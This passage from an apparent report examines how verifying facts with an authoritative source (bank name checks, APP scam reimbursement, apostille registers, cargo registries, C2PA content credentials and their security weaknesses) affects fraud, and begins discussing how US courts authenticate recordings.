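Chips don't protect online purchases, and many people expected counterfeiters to move online. In Britain, online card fraud rose after 2005 and peaked in 2008, according to Dark Reading's *EMV*. Online shopping was also growing, which could account for some of the rise. In the United States, a Kansas City Fed study found that online fraud on the networks that grew out of cash machines rose from 2.1 cents per $100 in 2013 to 8.5 cents in 2015, just before the liability change. It rose by less than 3 cents over the next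 two years, and then fell. Someone comparing only 2013 with 2017 could wrongly attribute the whole rise to chips, although most of it came before the liability change.

British online card fraud cost £423.5 million in 2025, about the same as in 2016, but the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million, so the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Banks now often require a one-time passcode, and criminals respond by persuading customers to read the code out. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require this kind of authentication.

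### Asking whose account it is

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal deceives the account holder into making the transfer, for example with fake escrow instructions. British banks used to send money by account number and ignore the name the customer typed. Under Confirmation of Payee, the customer's bank checks the name with the recipient's bank and tells the customer whether it is a match, a close match or no match.

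The regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to adopt the check, and most of their accounts had it by July 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reported the first results. Payments sent to the wrong account by mistake fell, but scams in which a criminal poses as a genuine payee, which the check is meant to prevent, kept rising as a share of payments. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, however, these scams fell at institutions that offered the check and rose at those that did not. The institutions without it soon received more of these scams than the six largest groups, despite being much smaller. The consumer group Which? pointed out in *The Payment Systems Regulator's consultation on CP21/6 Confirmation of Payee Phase 2* that the regulator had expected any movement of scams to institutions without the check to be limited.

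The check now covers more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the main British system, and banks make over 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. Wider coverage removed the easiest way to avoid the check, but criminals had others. In 2021 banks told the regulator that fraudsters were coaching victims to ignore a "no match" warning, for example by saying a new "safe account" was not on the system yet. Other fraudsters used accounts whose names did match.

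Warnings are easy to ignore when most are false alarms. The Irish central bank estimates that fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 payments. Suppose that rate also held for payments to new recipients, and that 2% of genuine payments and 80% of fraudulent ones produced a "no match" warning (both percentages are invented). Only about 1 warning in 250 would then involve fraud.

UK Finance's figures fit what a name check can and can't do. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else cost £139 million in 2025, under a quarter of APP losses. In 2020 they made up more than half of a £421 million total, so losses from them have fallen by at least a third. Scams in which victims pay exactly the person they meant to pay, such as a fake investment adviser, cost £437 million, up 35% in a year. The bank correctly confirms the adviser's name, but the lie is about the investment. Other things also changed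 after 2020, so the fall in redirected payments can't all be attributed to the name check.

### Making both banks pay

Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most people who lose money to APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts. Banks can refuse to reimburse customers who were very careless, and can deduct up to £100 from a claim. Phoebe Seers wrote for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country required such reimbursement.

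Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that losses on Faster Payments were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The evaluation found no evidence that people had become less careful, perhaps because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule.

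Yet the industry's own loss totals rose, as this table shows in millions of pounds. The 2026 figures come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Period | APP scams | Fraud the customer did not authorise |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 420.7 | 783.8 |
| 2021 | 583.2 | 730.4 |
| 2022 | 485.2 | 726.9 |
| 2023 | 459.7 | 708.7 |
| 2024 | 484.0 | 744.2 |
| 2025 | 576.4 | 703.4 |
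| First half of 2026 | 316.0 | 343.5 |

APP losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier. Frontier attributes the difference between its figures and UK Finance's partly to timing. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams take about 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 came from scams that happened before the rule. UK Finance also includes businesses and payments abroad. The delay is a reasonable explanation for 2025, but it becomes less convincing with each further half-year that losses grow. Frontier could not yet measure the change in investment scams, the largest category.

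It is also hard to say how much of the £73 million fall the rule caused, because the rule applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports that losses were already falling in early 2024. That could have been a trend unrelated to the rule, or banks may have prepared early, since the regulator had settled the details in December 2023.

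Frontier's best evidence is that fraud rates fell most where the rule created the most new liability. The five institutions that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut at all. Unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so this pattern probably overstates the rule's effect. But one institution described the rule as "the main driver behind the investment", and others told Frontier that it had led them to act. Frontier concluded that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator went further, attributing the whole £73 million fall to the rule in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

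Some fraud probably moved to payments abroad, where reported losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier put the extra cost to banks at £44–56 million a year, which left a net benefit of £17–29 million. If all £39 million of the rise abroad came from criminals avoiding the rule, the fall in fraud would shrink to £34 million, less than the added cost. That is a worst case, and the calculation combines figures that count scams by different dates. Frontier also thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, which would make the benefit larger than it looks.

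### The European name check

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before a euro transfer. Almost 3,000 payment firms had joined the scheme by February 2026, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Update on the Payments landscape* (2026). The check is meant to reduce fraudulent bank transfers, which totaled €2.5 billion in Europe in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*.

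Early results measure use more than fraud. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* counts 57.4 million requests in the service's first five months. In a survey, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the check, and half of those said it or a similar service had helped prevent a wrong transfer. These answers don't show how many payments were fraudulent. Irish payment fraud rose 27% in 2025, to €179 million, but the check was in force for less than three months of that year.

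The Netherlands started checking names against IBANs earlier. SurePay, which sells the Dutch service, claims in PYMNTS's *SurePay, SEPAmail.eu and StreamMind Target Cross-Border Payments Fraud* that reported scams among its customers fell 81% after 2017. *IBAN-name check*, by PwC's consultancy Strategy&, describes a Dutch bank where invoice fraud fell at home and moved to payments abroad. A Europe-wide check should make that move harder, but payments outside Europe remain exposed. In Ireland, 70% of fraud by value already involved accounts abroad, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

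### Certificates that can be looked up

Employers and universities often have to judge foreign certificates whose stamps they have never seen. Under the Hague Apostille Convention of 1961, an official in the country of origin attaches a one-page certificate, called an apostille, confirming the signature and seal on a public document. The convention requires the issuing authority to keep a register and to tell anyone who asks whether an apostille matches it. Many authorities now put the register online, so a university can enter the apostille's number and date instead of studying the stamp.

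A basic register confirms only that an apostille with a given number exists. A forger can copy the number from a genuine apostille onto a different document, and the register will still confirm it. Registers that display the underlying document, or a description of it, prevent this. An apostille also authenticates only the signature, not the contents. If a notary certifies a copy of a fake diploma, the apostille on the notary's signature is still genuine.

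Lenders face a similar problem with payslips and tax returns, which are easy to fake. With the borrower's consent, an American lender can get a summary of past returns directly from the Internal Revenue Service, or pay records from a company that collects them from employers. Since 2016 the mortgage buyer Fannie Mae has agreed not to make lenders buy back a loan because of a wrong income figure if its system had validated the figure this way. Lenders therefore benefit from checking with the source, much as English conveyancers benefit from following HM Land Registry's identity standard.

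The European Union wants to bring many of these checks together. A 2024 law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026, and many banks and other private services will have to accept it about a year later. The wallet can hold attestations, or signed statements of facts such as a degree or professional licence. Governments must let approved issuers check these facts against the public register that holds them, which the law calls the authentic source. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know whether wallets reduce certificate forgery.

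### Cargoes pledged twice

Banks lend against oil at sea and metal in warehouses, relying on documents that represent the goods. A bill of lading, for example, entitles its holder to collect a cargo from the ship. In April 2020 the Singapore oil trader Hin Leong collapsed, owing nearly $4 billion to more than 20 banks. Its founder, Lim Oon Kuin, had concealed about $800 million in trading losses. The company's court-appointed managers reported forged documents and cargoes pledged to more than one lender. In 2024 a court convicted Lim of cheating HSBC out of about $112 million with documents for oil sales that never took place.

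In October 2020, a few months after the collapse, Singapore's banks, led by DBS and Standard Chartered, began testing a shared registry. Each bank registers the cargoes it finances, and a second bank that tries to register the same cargo receives a warning. Invoice exchanges in India had adopted a similar system in 2018. Such a system can compare coded fingerprints of the documents, so competitors don't see each other's customers. Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 instead gives electronic bills of lading the same legal force as paper ones, provided the system lets only one holder control each document at a time.

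The registry exposes a second pledge of something already pledged, as Egypt's property archive did for land. It can't catch the HSBC fraud, because an invented sale that no other bank has financed produces no conflict. To catch that, HSBC needed to ask the supposed buyers, using contact details Hin Leong hadn't supplied. Register entries also don't prove what is inside a warehouse. In 2023 the London Metal Exchange discovered that bags recorded as nickel contained stones. Frauds on the scale of Hin Leong are so rare that a few years without one wouldn't show that the registries work.

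### When asking the source works

Checking with the source works only if someone holds an authoritative record of the fact. Banks know whose name is on an account, but have no record of whether an investment is real. Britain's financial industry is trying to fill part of that gap with a shared list of registered investment firms.

The check also has to be cheap enough to run every time. Banks can check every new payee because each request costs little, whereas Los Angeles stopped sending postcards to owners partly because of a $7 fee. The source must also be hard to impersonate. Confirmation of Payee requests go between banks, where a criminal can't easily answer them, but a scammer can still phone the victim, pretend to be the bank and explain the warning away.

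Finally, someone able to improve the check should pay when it fails. The arrangements differ:

| Check | Who holds the record | Who usually pays if fraud succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pay | The company that wrote the cheque | The bank or the company, depending on their contract |
| Chip card in a shop | The card's issuer | The issuer, or the shop if it has no chip reader |
| British payee check | The recipient's bank | Both banks equally, within the limits |
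| European payee check | The recipient's bank | The payer, unless a bank failed to do the check properly |
| Apostille register | The issuing authority | Whoever relied on the document |
| Cargo registry | The participating banks | The lender |

Before 2024, British banks that opened accounts for criminals paid little of the losses from the resulting scams. The evaluation found that banks put more effort into finding such accounts once they owed half of each reimbursement. Checks also need to cover nearly everyone, because fraud moved to British institutions without the name check and to foreign shops without chip readers.

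### Objections

Any system that answers questions about people can reveal too much. When a name is almost right, the European check gives the sender's bank the account holder's full name, as PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) explains. Someone who knows an account number and part of a name could use the check to learn the rest. A plain yes or no would reveal less, but it would help less with spelling mistakes. The European wallet can prove that its holder is over 18 without giving a birth date, though the services that receive the proofs still need supervision.

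People without records do badly in these systems. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official identity document. Others have mismatched or incomplete records, such as a married name on one account and a birth name on another, or cash earnings that no employer reported. If institutions stop accepting paper because it is easy to fake, these people lose the only proof they had. EU law makes the digital identity wallet voluntary and forbids services from shutting out people who don't use one, but governments will have to keep the slower alternatives working.

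A central record also attracts thieves and can fail all at once. In 2015 criminals used stolen personal details to get past the Internal Revenue Service's identity questions and obtain other people's tax records. A forger with such records could produce fakes in which every figure is correct. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, which also runs a large American database of pay records. Checking each fact with the office that recorded it, as the European wallet's designers intend, spreads this risk better than copying everything into one database.

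Record-keepers also make mistakes, and a wrong entry does more harm when people trust it without checking further. Most claims against England's land register involve ordinary errors rather than forgery, and the state pays compensation for them. Someone who loses a job offer because a foreign register omits their diploma usually has no comparable compensation to claim, and may have trouble finding out which office made the mistake. A right to see the entry and have it corrected quickly would cost much less than compensation and catch many errors before anyone relied on them.

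## Content provenance standards and their tests, 2019 to 2026

A university can look up a foreign certificate because the office that issued it kept a record. Nobody keeps such a record of photographs and videos, so viewers have to judge the item itself or trust the person who supplied it. Content provenance standards are meant to fill this gap by having the camera or software create a record along with the photograph or video.

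Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter in 2019 to promote content provenance. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write a technical standard, and the first version came out that December. By September 2025 the coalition had more than 300 members, according to C2PA (2025). It calls its provenance records Content Credentials, and companies choose whether to use them.

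### How a photograph gets its record

C2PA (2026) sets out the process in version 2.3 of its specification. For a photograph, it works roughly like this:

1. The camera takes the picture and writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera's model and the place.
2. The camera computes a hash of the file, a long number that depends on every byte it covers. The hash becomes an assertion too, which C2PA calls a hard binding.
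3. The camera lists the hashes of all the assertions in a single claim, and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms whose key it is. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities.
5. If the camera is online, it can send the signature to a time-stamping authority, which confirms that the signature existed at that moment. An offline camera can add the timestamp later, if its certificate hasn't expired.
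6. When someone edits the picture, the editing program creates a new record with its own hash and signature. It lists the original as an ingredient and should keep the camera's record.
7. The viewer's software, called a validator, recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the certification authority on its trust list.

If a forger changes one pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the record. If the forger corrects that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if the forger corrects the claim too, the signature fails. The forger then has to sign again with a key whose certificate leads back to the trust list. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash as the first, whereas a party to an indented parchment could trace its cut edge.

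A validator distinguishes between valid and trusted records. A record is valid if nobody has changed it since it was signed, the certificate was in date and the validator has found no sign of revocation. It is trusted if the certificate also comes from an authority on the validator's list. A forger with a home-made certificate can produce a valid record, so viewers need to know whether a record is trusted or only valid.

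A later editor can remove some assertions, for example to hide where a source was standing, but must declare the removal in the new record. Nobody may remove the file's hash or the list of edits.

### When a platform strips the record

The record is usually stored inside the file. A website that shrinks a picture often discards the record, and even if it kept the record, the smaller file would no longer match the hash. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that sending a picture as a Facebook message and downloading it again removes the record.

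C2PA therefore allows another kind of link, called a soft binding, which depends on what the picture looks like instead of its exact bytes. One type is a watermark, an identifier that software hides in the picture through changes too small to notice. The software also stores a copy of the record in an online repository, and a validator can later read the identifier and fetch the copy. The other type is a fingerprint, a number that software computes from the picture's general appearance without altering it. Similar pictures have similar fingerprints, so a search can return the wrong record, and C2PA recommends that a person review any match.

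A recovered record proves less than one still in the file. The file's bytes have changed, so the hash check fails whether someone only resized the picture or also removed a person from it. The viewer can compare the picture with the thumbnail that many records include. This still relies on detecting alterations, though comparing two versions of a picture is much easier than judging one alone.

Someone could copy a watermark onto another picture and so link a genuine record to a fake, or damage a watermark and leave an AI picture with no trace of its origin. A watermark and a signature can also contradict each other. If a person opens a watermarked AI image in an editing program that signs its output, the result may carry a valid signature with no mention of AI, and a viewer who checks only the signature will miss the watermark.

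In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft argued for combining signatures, watermarks and fingerprints, partly because a signature is hard to forge but easy to strip, while a watermark survives resizing but is less certain. They also warned that attackers could make genuine content look synthetic, for example by making a trivial AI edit to an embarrassing photograph so that it picks up an AI label.

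### What a valid signature leaves open

A trusted record shows that a known product signed the file and that nobody has since changed the parts the record protects, but it doesn't show that the scene was real. C2PA says its records are not a judgement about whether the information in them is true.

A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, a picture on a screen or a forged deed just as it would sign one of a real event. Someone can also attach a false caption to an unaltered photograph, and the photograph's provenance record will still be correct.

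A C2PA record usually doesn't identify the photographer. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, the signer has been hardware or software, and the core standard no longer covers named people. C2PA made the change partly to protect privacy. A notary certifies who signed a document, but under C2PA the viewer learns only the make of the camera and has to find out separately who used it.

The signer is not responsible for every detail in the file. Under the specification, the signer is responsible for a location only if the camera puts it in one of its own assertions. If the location is in the file's ordinary metadata, the signer does not vouch for its accuracy, even when the hash covers it. Few viewers would know to check which part of the file a location came from.

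### The April 2026 security analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They tested the specification and several validators, and used formal methods, which search mathematically for ways a protocol can go wrong. They identified two security goals that C2PA claims to meet, added three that they consider essential, and concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

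| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the record | Yes | Validators can accept signatures made with stolen or misused keys |
| Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | The same problem |
| The camera and the validator agree on the timestamp | No | Someone can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Validators agree with each other | No | The same picture passes in one and fails in another |
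| Validators detect changes to any part of the file | No | Some parts, such as location data, can lie outside the hash |

"None" is less serious than it sounds for the two claimed goals, because a forger without a usable key still can't alter the protected parts of a signed file without breaking the signature. The goals fail when the forger has a usable key, because the validator may not notice that the issuer has revoked the certificate.

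Neal Krawetz, one of the researchers, was already a leading critic of C2PA, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely. However, several of the tests used public validators, so others can repeat them.

### Cameras that signed fakes

Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI image. In November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues ran the image through two validators. Adobe's validator reported that the signature was valid and Verifieddit reported that it was invalid, but neither result included the revocation.

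Validators can miss a revocation because the online check is optional. C2PA made it optional to protect viewers' privacy, since each query could show the certificate's issuer which picture someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a validator could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal much less, but C2PA forbids such lists. Their proposal seems better because it would limit what is revealed without letting validators skip the check.

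Even a compulsory revocation check would let some forgeries through. Under the specification, a signature stays valid if it has a trusted timestamp from before the revocation. Otherwise, the discovery of a flaw in a camera would invalidate every genuine photograph it had taken. But the same rule protects a fake signed before the flaw was discovered, unless the issuer backdates the revocation to before the forgery.

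Google's Pixel Camera app had a similar problem to the Nikon. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated picture that validated as an unedited photograph from the app, which holds Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating C2PA has defined. YouTube also labelled a fake video by Buchanan as captured with a camera, and removed the label after the article appeared. Buchanan had reported the weaknesses at least 90 days before publishing, and thinks some of them can't realistically be fixed on existing phones.

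Buchanan got the phone to sign a file that had not come from its camera, without breaking the cryptography or extracting the secret key. This resembles the seller impersonations in which criminals used a real notary's credentials without the notary's consent. A notary can testify that the signing never happened, as Kimberly Philbrick did about Graceland, but there is no journal to check for the phone's signatures.

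Suppose, for illustration, that 1 picture in 10 is fake and that half of the genuine ones carry a camera's signature. If 1 fake in 1,000 also carries one, about 1 signed picture in 4,500 is fake, but if 1 fake in 5 does, more than 4% of signed pictures are fake. So a camera's signature, like an engraved portrait on an identity card, is strong evidence only while it is hard to fake.

### Dates, places and expired records

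A timestamp protects the signature, but the signed part of the file does not refer to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues could therefore replace one timestamp with another, and validators displayed the new date and gave no warning. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so the replacement should make a picture look newer than it is, not older. Someone could still use this to pass off an old war photograph as this week's news.

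Locations were easier to change because Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored them in a part of the file that the hash did not cover. The researchers inserted a false location, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed it without a warning. C2PA lets camera makers leave parts of the file out of the hash so that people can delete private details later. The researchers suggest protecting the whole file and using further signatures to authorise deletions.

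Validators also return different results for pictures that nobody has tampered with. They may support different versions of the standard or use different trust lists. In January 2026 C2PA froze an older, interim trust list. C2PA's *FAQs* say that validators may still accept signatures under the old list but don't have to, so two validators that both follow the rules can return opposite results for the same picture.

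Provenance records can also stop validating over time. An image from a C2PA trial by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for longer than that, 22 months. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes the remedy, a trusted timestamp proving that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. The C2PA specification recommends a timestamp but doesn't require one.

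### C2PA's answers

C2PA published its fullest reply to its critics in September 2025, seven months before the analysis, defending its certificates as the same well-tested technology that protects websites and signed PDF files. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that but object to how C2PA has combined the pieces. C2PA also wrote that it had not asked for an independent review, though it knew of two public ones, from the US standards institute NIST and from the National Security Agency with its foreign partners.

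The conformance programme addresses badly built products by evaluating cameras, editing software and validators and listing those that pass. Certification authorities issue certificates on the new trust list only to products that have passed, and each certificate records the product's assurance level. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification. The comparison understates the problem, because Wi-Fi certification checks that honest manufacturers' products work together, whereas a camera's signature has to withstand an owner who wants to misuse the camera.

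Sources disagree about how strict the programme's checks are. C2PA says the programme holds companies accountable to security requirements. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that in the first phase companies declared their own compliance, because audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues studied version 0.1 of the programme and found that it certified products without a technical review. The programme may have become stricter since, but the Pixel Camera app had its highest rating when Buchanan's fake passed.

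C2PA's *FAQs* also state that faking a record would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which they call "infeasible". The Nikon and Pixel cases contradict this.

Version 2.3, from January 2026, lets software declare which version of the standard it followed and which trust list it used when checking an ingredient. This helps explain why validators disagree, but the declaration is optional and validators may ignore it. Version 2.3 also advises camera makers to include ordinary metadata in the hash where they can, but it leaves the online revocation check optional. Golaszewski and colleagues say the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 include some of the changes they suggested. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

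The researchers still call C2PA a promising idea, but advise against relying on it for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

### How many pictures carry a record

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations, runs a project called Metawatch that looks for C2PA records in pictures on websites. In its sample of 1 July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* counted 15 records among 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The May figure was 0.09%, based on 4 records, but these counts are too small to show a reliable trend.

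Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, so no picture in the sample had a record signed by a camera. Metawatch counts only records that survive to publication, so more photographs may have had one originally.

Two of the 15 records failed validation. One had an expired certificate, and the other belonged to a file that had changed after signing. IPTC notes that such changes usually come from web services that recompress pictures. Neither failure suggests fraud. If most validation failures are innocent, viewers will learn to ignore them, as many bank customers ignore "no match" warnings.

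Publishers can avoid the problem by signing a picture again after they resize it. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes add-ons for Drupal, a popular system for building websites. One reads the record of an uploaded picture, another lets the editor choose an AI label, and a third signs the published copies. In October 2026 the UK government announced that it was trying out Content Credentials on some of its own material (Government Communications' *Content Credentials*). A government department can sign everything it publishes, which helps people recognise its genuine announcements but doesn't help them judge pictures from anyone else.

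Social platforms have less reason to cooperate. Goedecke estimates that a provenance record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, and expects that platforms would keep it only if regulation required it. C2PA considers the extra size negligible. Adding 100-kilobyte records to a billion pictures would take 100 terabytes, which a large platform could easily store. Sending the record with every view would cost more, but the standard lets platforms store it separately and send it only on request, so cost seems a weak excuse. Platforms also have to show what they find, and a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator found gaps in how they label AI content.

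### What people make of a missing label

As long as so few pictures carry a record, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose again that 1 picture in 10 is fake and that no fake carries a camera's record. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a picture without a record is fake depends on the share of genuine pictures that have one.

| Genuine pictures with a surviving record | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
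|---|---|
| 0.22% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

At Metawatch's rate, a viewer learns nothing from a missing record. At a rate of 90%, a missing record is a good reason to ask questions, but almost half of the pictures without one are still genuine. These genuine pictures probably come disproportionately from people with old phones or people who removed the record for their own safety.

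Labels for AI content have a similar problem, because people may take an unlabelled picture to be real. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues, people who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. This is known as the implied truth effect. Companies such as OpenAI label their output, but someone running an open-source generator at home can produce pictures with no label, and these may become more convincing as companies label more consistently.

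Broken records can mislead people too. In 2023 Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with provenance information. The information made them more doubtful of deceptive posts, as intended, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some people also came to disbelieve honest posts. That would be a real problem, since 2 of Metawatch's 15 records failed for apparently innocent reasons. Validators could reduce it by explaining the failure in plain words, such as "this website resized the picture", though they often can't tell resizing from tampering.

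### Disclosure laws and privacy

Laws may raise coverage faster than companies would. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties began to apply in August 2026, requires companies to mark what their AI systems generate in a way that software can detect. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act doesn't require C2PA. Pagano advises publishers that they must provide the visible label and that a signature is extra evidence. Masnick (2026) reports in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that the rules led Anthropic to watermark text written by its AI.

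California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025, requires large AI companies to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer a free tool for detecting them. From January 2027, it requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to record provenance data. The platform rule matters most because many provenance records are now lost on platforms.

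These laws do not stop fraudsters who ignore them. The operator of OnlyFake, for example, would have been unlikely to label its fake passports as artificial. The laws make honest content easier to recognise, which helps only once enough of it is labelled.

They also create risks for people with good reasons to hide. Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker who records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it on anonymously. Her distributors require C2PA, so she uses editing software that supports it, and the software asked for her name and email address when she installed it. The footage could then identify her, even though she never used AI. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA lets people remove some sensitive details and asks companies to make its use voluntary, but that companies can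 build products that ignore these provisions.

Watermark recovery makes the problem worse. The filmmaker could strip the record from her file, but if her software had also added a watermark and stored a copy of the record in an online repository, someone else could recover it. The feature that protects records from careless platforms also makes them harder for a person to delete. C2PA leaves the privacy rules to whoever runs the repository. Software should ask before storing a copy, and should keep names out of the record unless the user adds them for that file.

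### Compared with registries, notaries and insurers

C2PA has the basic structure of an institution. It decides which authorities and products to trust, can withdraw that trust, and inspects its members to some degree. The table compares it with the other institutions.

| | C2PA | Title registry | Notary | Title insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it vouches for | A listed product signed this file | This person owns this land | This person signed this document | The buyer's title is sound, apart from listed exceptions |
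| What happens to a bad record | The issuer can revoke the certificate, but validators may not look | Officials or a court can correct the entry | A court can set the document aside | The insurer defends the title in court |
| Who pays for a successful forgery | Nobody has promised to | The state | The notary's bond or insurance, if any | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Who supervises | C2PA, partly on members' own word | The government and courts | The state | State regulators |

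C2PA's trust list shows which authorities may issue certificates to cameras. Unlike HM Land Registry's register, which has records of particular houses, it holds nothing about particular photographs. C2PA's nearest equivalent to a source check is the revocation query, which validators may skip. An outdated trust list also has the same weakness as Egypt's outdated property archive.

A dishonest notary can lose the office, pay damages or go to prison, but a camera can't be punished, so the discipline has to fall on its maker. Nikon did revoke its certificate, which presumably embarrassed the company and left its customers with fewer usable signatures. But the companies whose validators went on accepting the certificate suffered no penalty. A rule that removed validators from the approved list unless they checked for revocation would be an easy improvement.

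The biggest difference is compensation for losses. C2PA publishes its specification "as is", and whoever implements or uses it bears "the entire risk". If a newspaper prints a signed fake, neither the camera's maker nor the certification authority has promised to compensate anyone. Card networks can hold shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit-card fraud, and a similar rule could make a platform liable if it displays "captured with a camera" without checking whether the signing certificate has been revoked. Setting the amount would be harder, because the loss from a forged deed is roughly the price of the house, but nobody can say in advance how much harm a fake photograph of a politician will do or who will suffer it.

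A major advantage of C2PA over these institutions is that it can cover everyday media. Its specification is free to use, a signature costs almost nothing once the camera has a certificate, and the camera can sign offline. Few people would pay even a small fee to register a holiday photograph, and hardly anyone knows in advance which photograph will matter. A passer-by who films a shooting doesn't have time to find a notary, but a phone can sign the video before any dispute begins. If the people in the video later call it a fake, the passer-by can offer the signature as evidence in addition to their own word.

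Institutions can also use signed pictures as one condition among several. An insurer could ask a customer to photograph a dented car through its app, which would add a code sent at that moment to the signed record. To submit an old or AI-generated picture, the customer would need a compromised phone or would have to photograph a screen. That may be enough protection for a small claim, and the insurer can still send someone to look at the car when the claim is large.

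## Courts and fabricated recordings, 2019 to 2026

Courts usually can't set conditions for how a recording is made, because the event is over by the time the recording reaches a judge. An insurer can set them before anyone photographs a dented car. People who sell a house know in advance that they will need proof, but people who witness an assault or a car crash rarely do.

### Getting a recording before a jury

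Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low threshold for authenticating recordings in American federal courts. A party offering a recording must produce enough evidence to "support a finding" that it is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to believe that the recording is genuine, only that a reasonable jury could. The jury then decides how much weight it deserves. For a video, testimony from someone who was there that it is accurate is usually enough. For an audio recording, testimony from someone who recognises the speaker's voice can be enough, although voice clones now fool most listeners.

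Rule 902 lets some items in without a live witness. They include public documents with an official seal and signature, certified copies of public records, and documents with a notary's certificate of acknowledgment. A buyer can therefore put a recorded deed in evidence without bringing the notary or the county clerk to court. The other side can still try to prove that the deed is forged.

Since 2017 the rule has also covered some electronic evidence. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) summarises the two newer provisions as applying to records generated by an electronic process and to data copied from a device such as a phone. A qualified person certifies in writing that the process is accurate, or that the copy matches the original, which is normally checked by comparing hashes. A matching hash shows that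 the copy is identical to the file on the phone, but not that the phone's camera recorded the file.

These shortcuts mostly help institutions. A bank can certify recordings from its own security cameras, but nobody can certify a video from an unknown phone. Rule 902 also omits federally recognised Indian tribes from the governments whose sealed records need no witness, and in some recent cases prosecutors failed to prove that a defendant or victim was Indian. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, voted 8 to 1 to propose adding the tribes.

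### How photographs became evidence

Courts had a similar problem with photographs in the nineteenth century, when some judges treated the camera as an ideal witness. In 1882 Georgia's Supreme Court approved the use of a photograph of a dead man's cut throat, and wrote that it could not conceive of a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". Some people already knew that photographers could cheat. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) describes William Mumler, who in the 1860s sold portraits in which the sitters' dead relatives seemed to float above them. Experienced photographers watched him work in his studio and could not find the trick.

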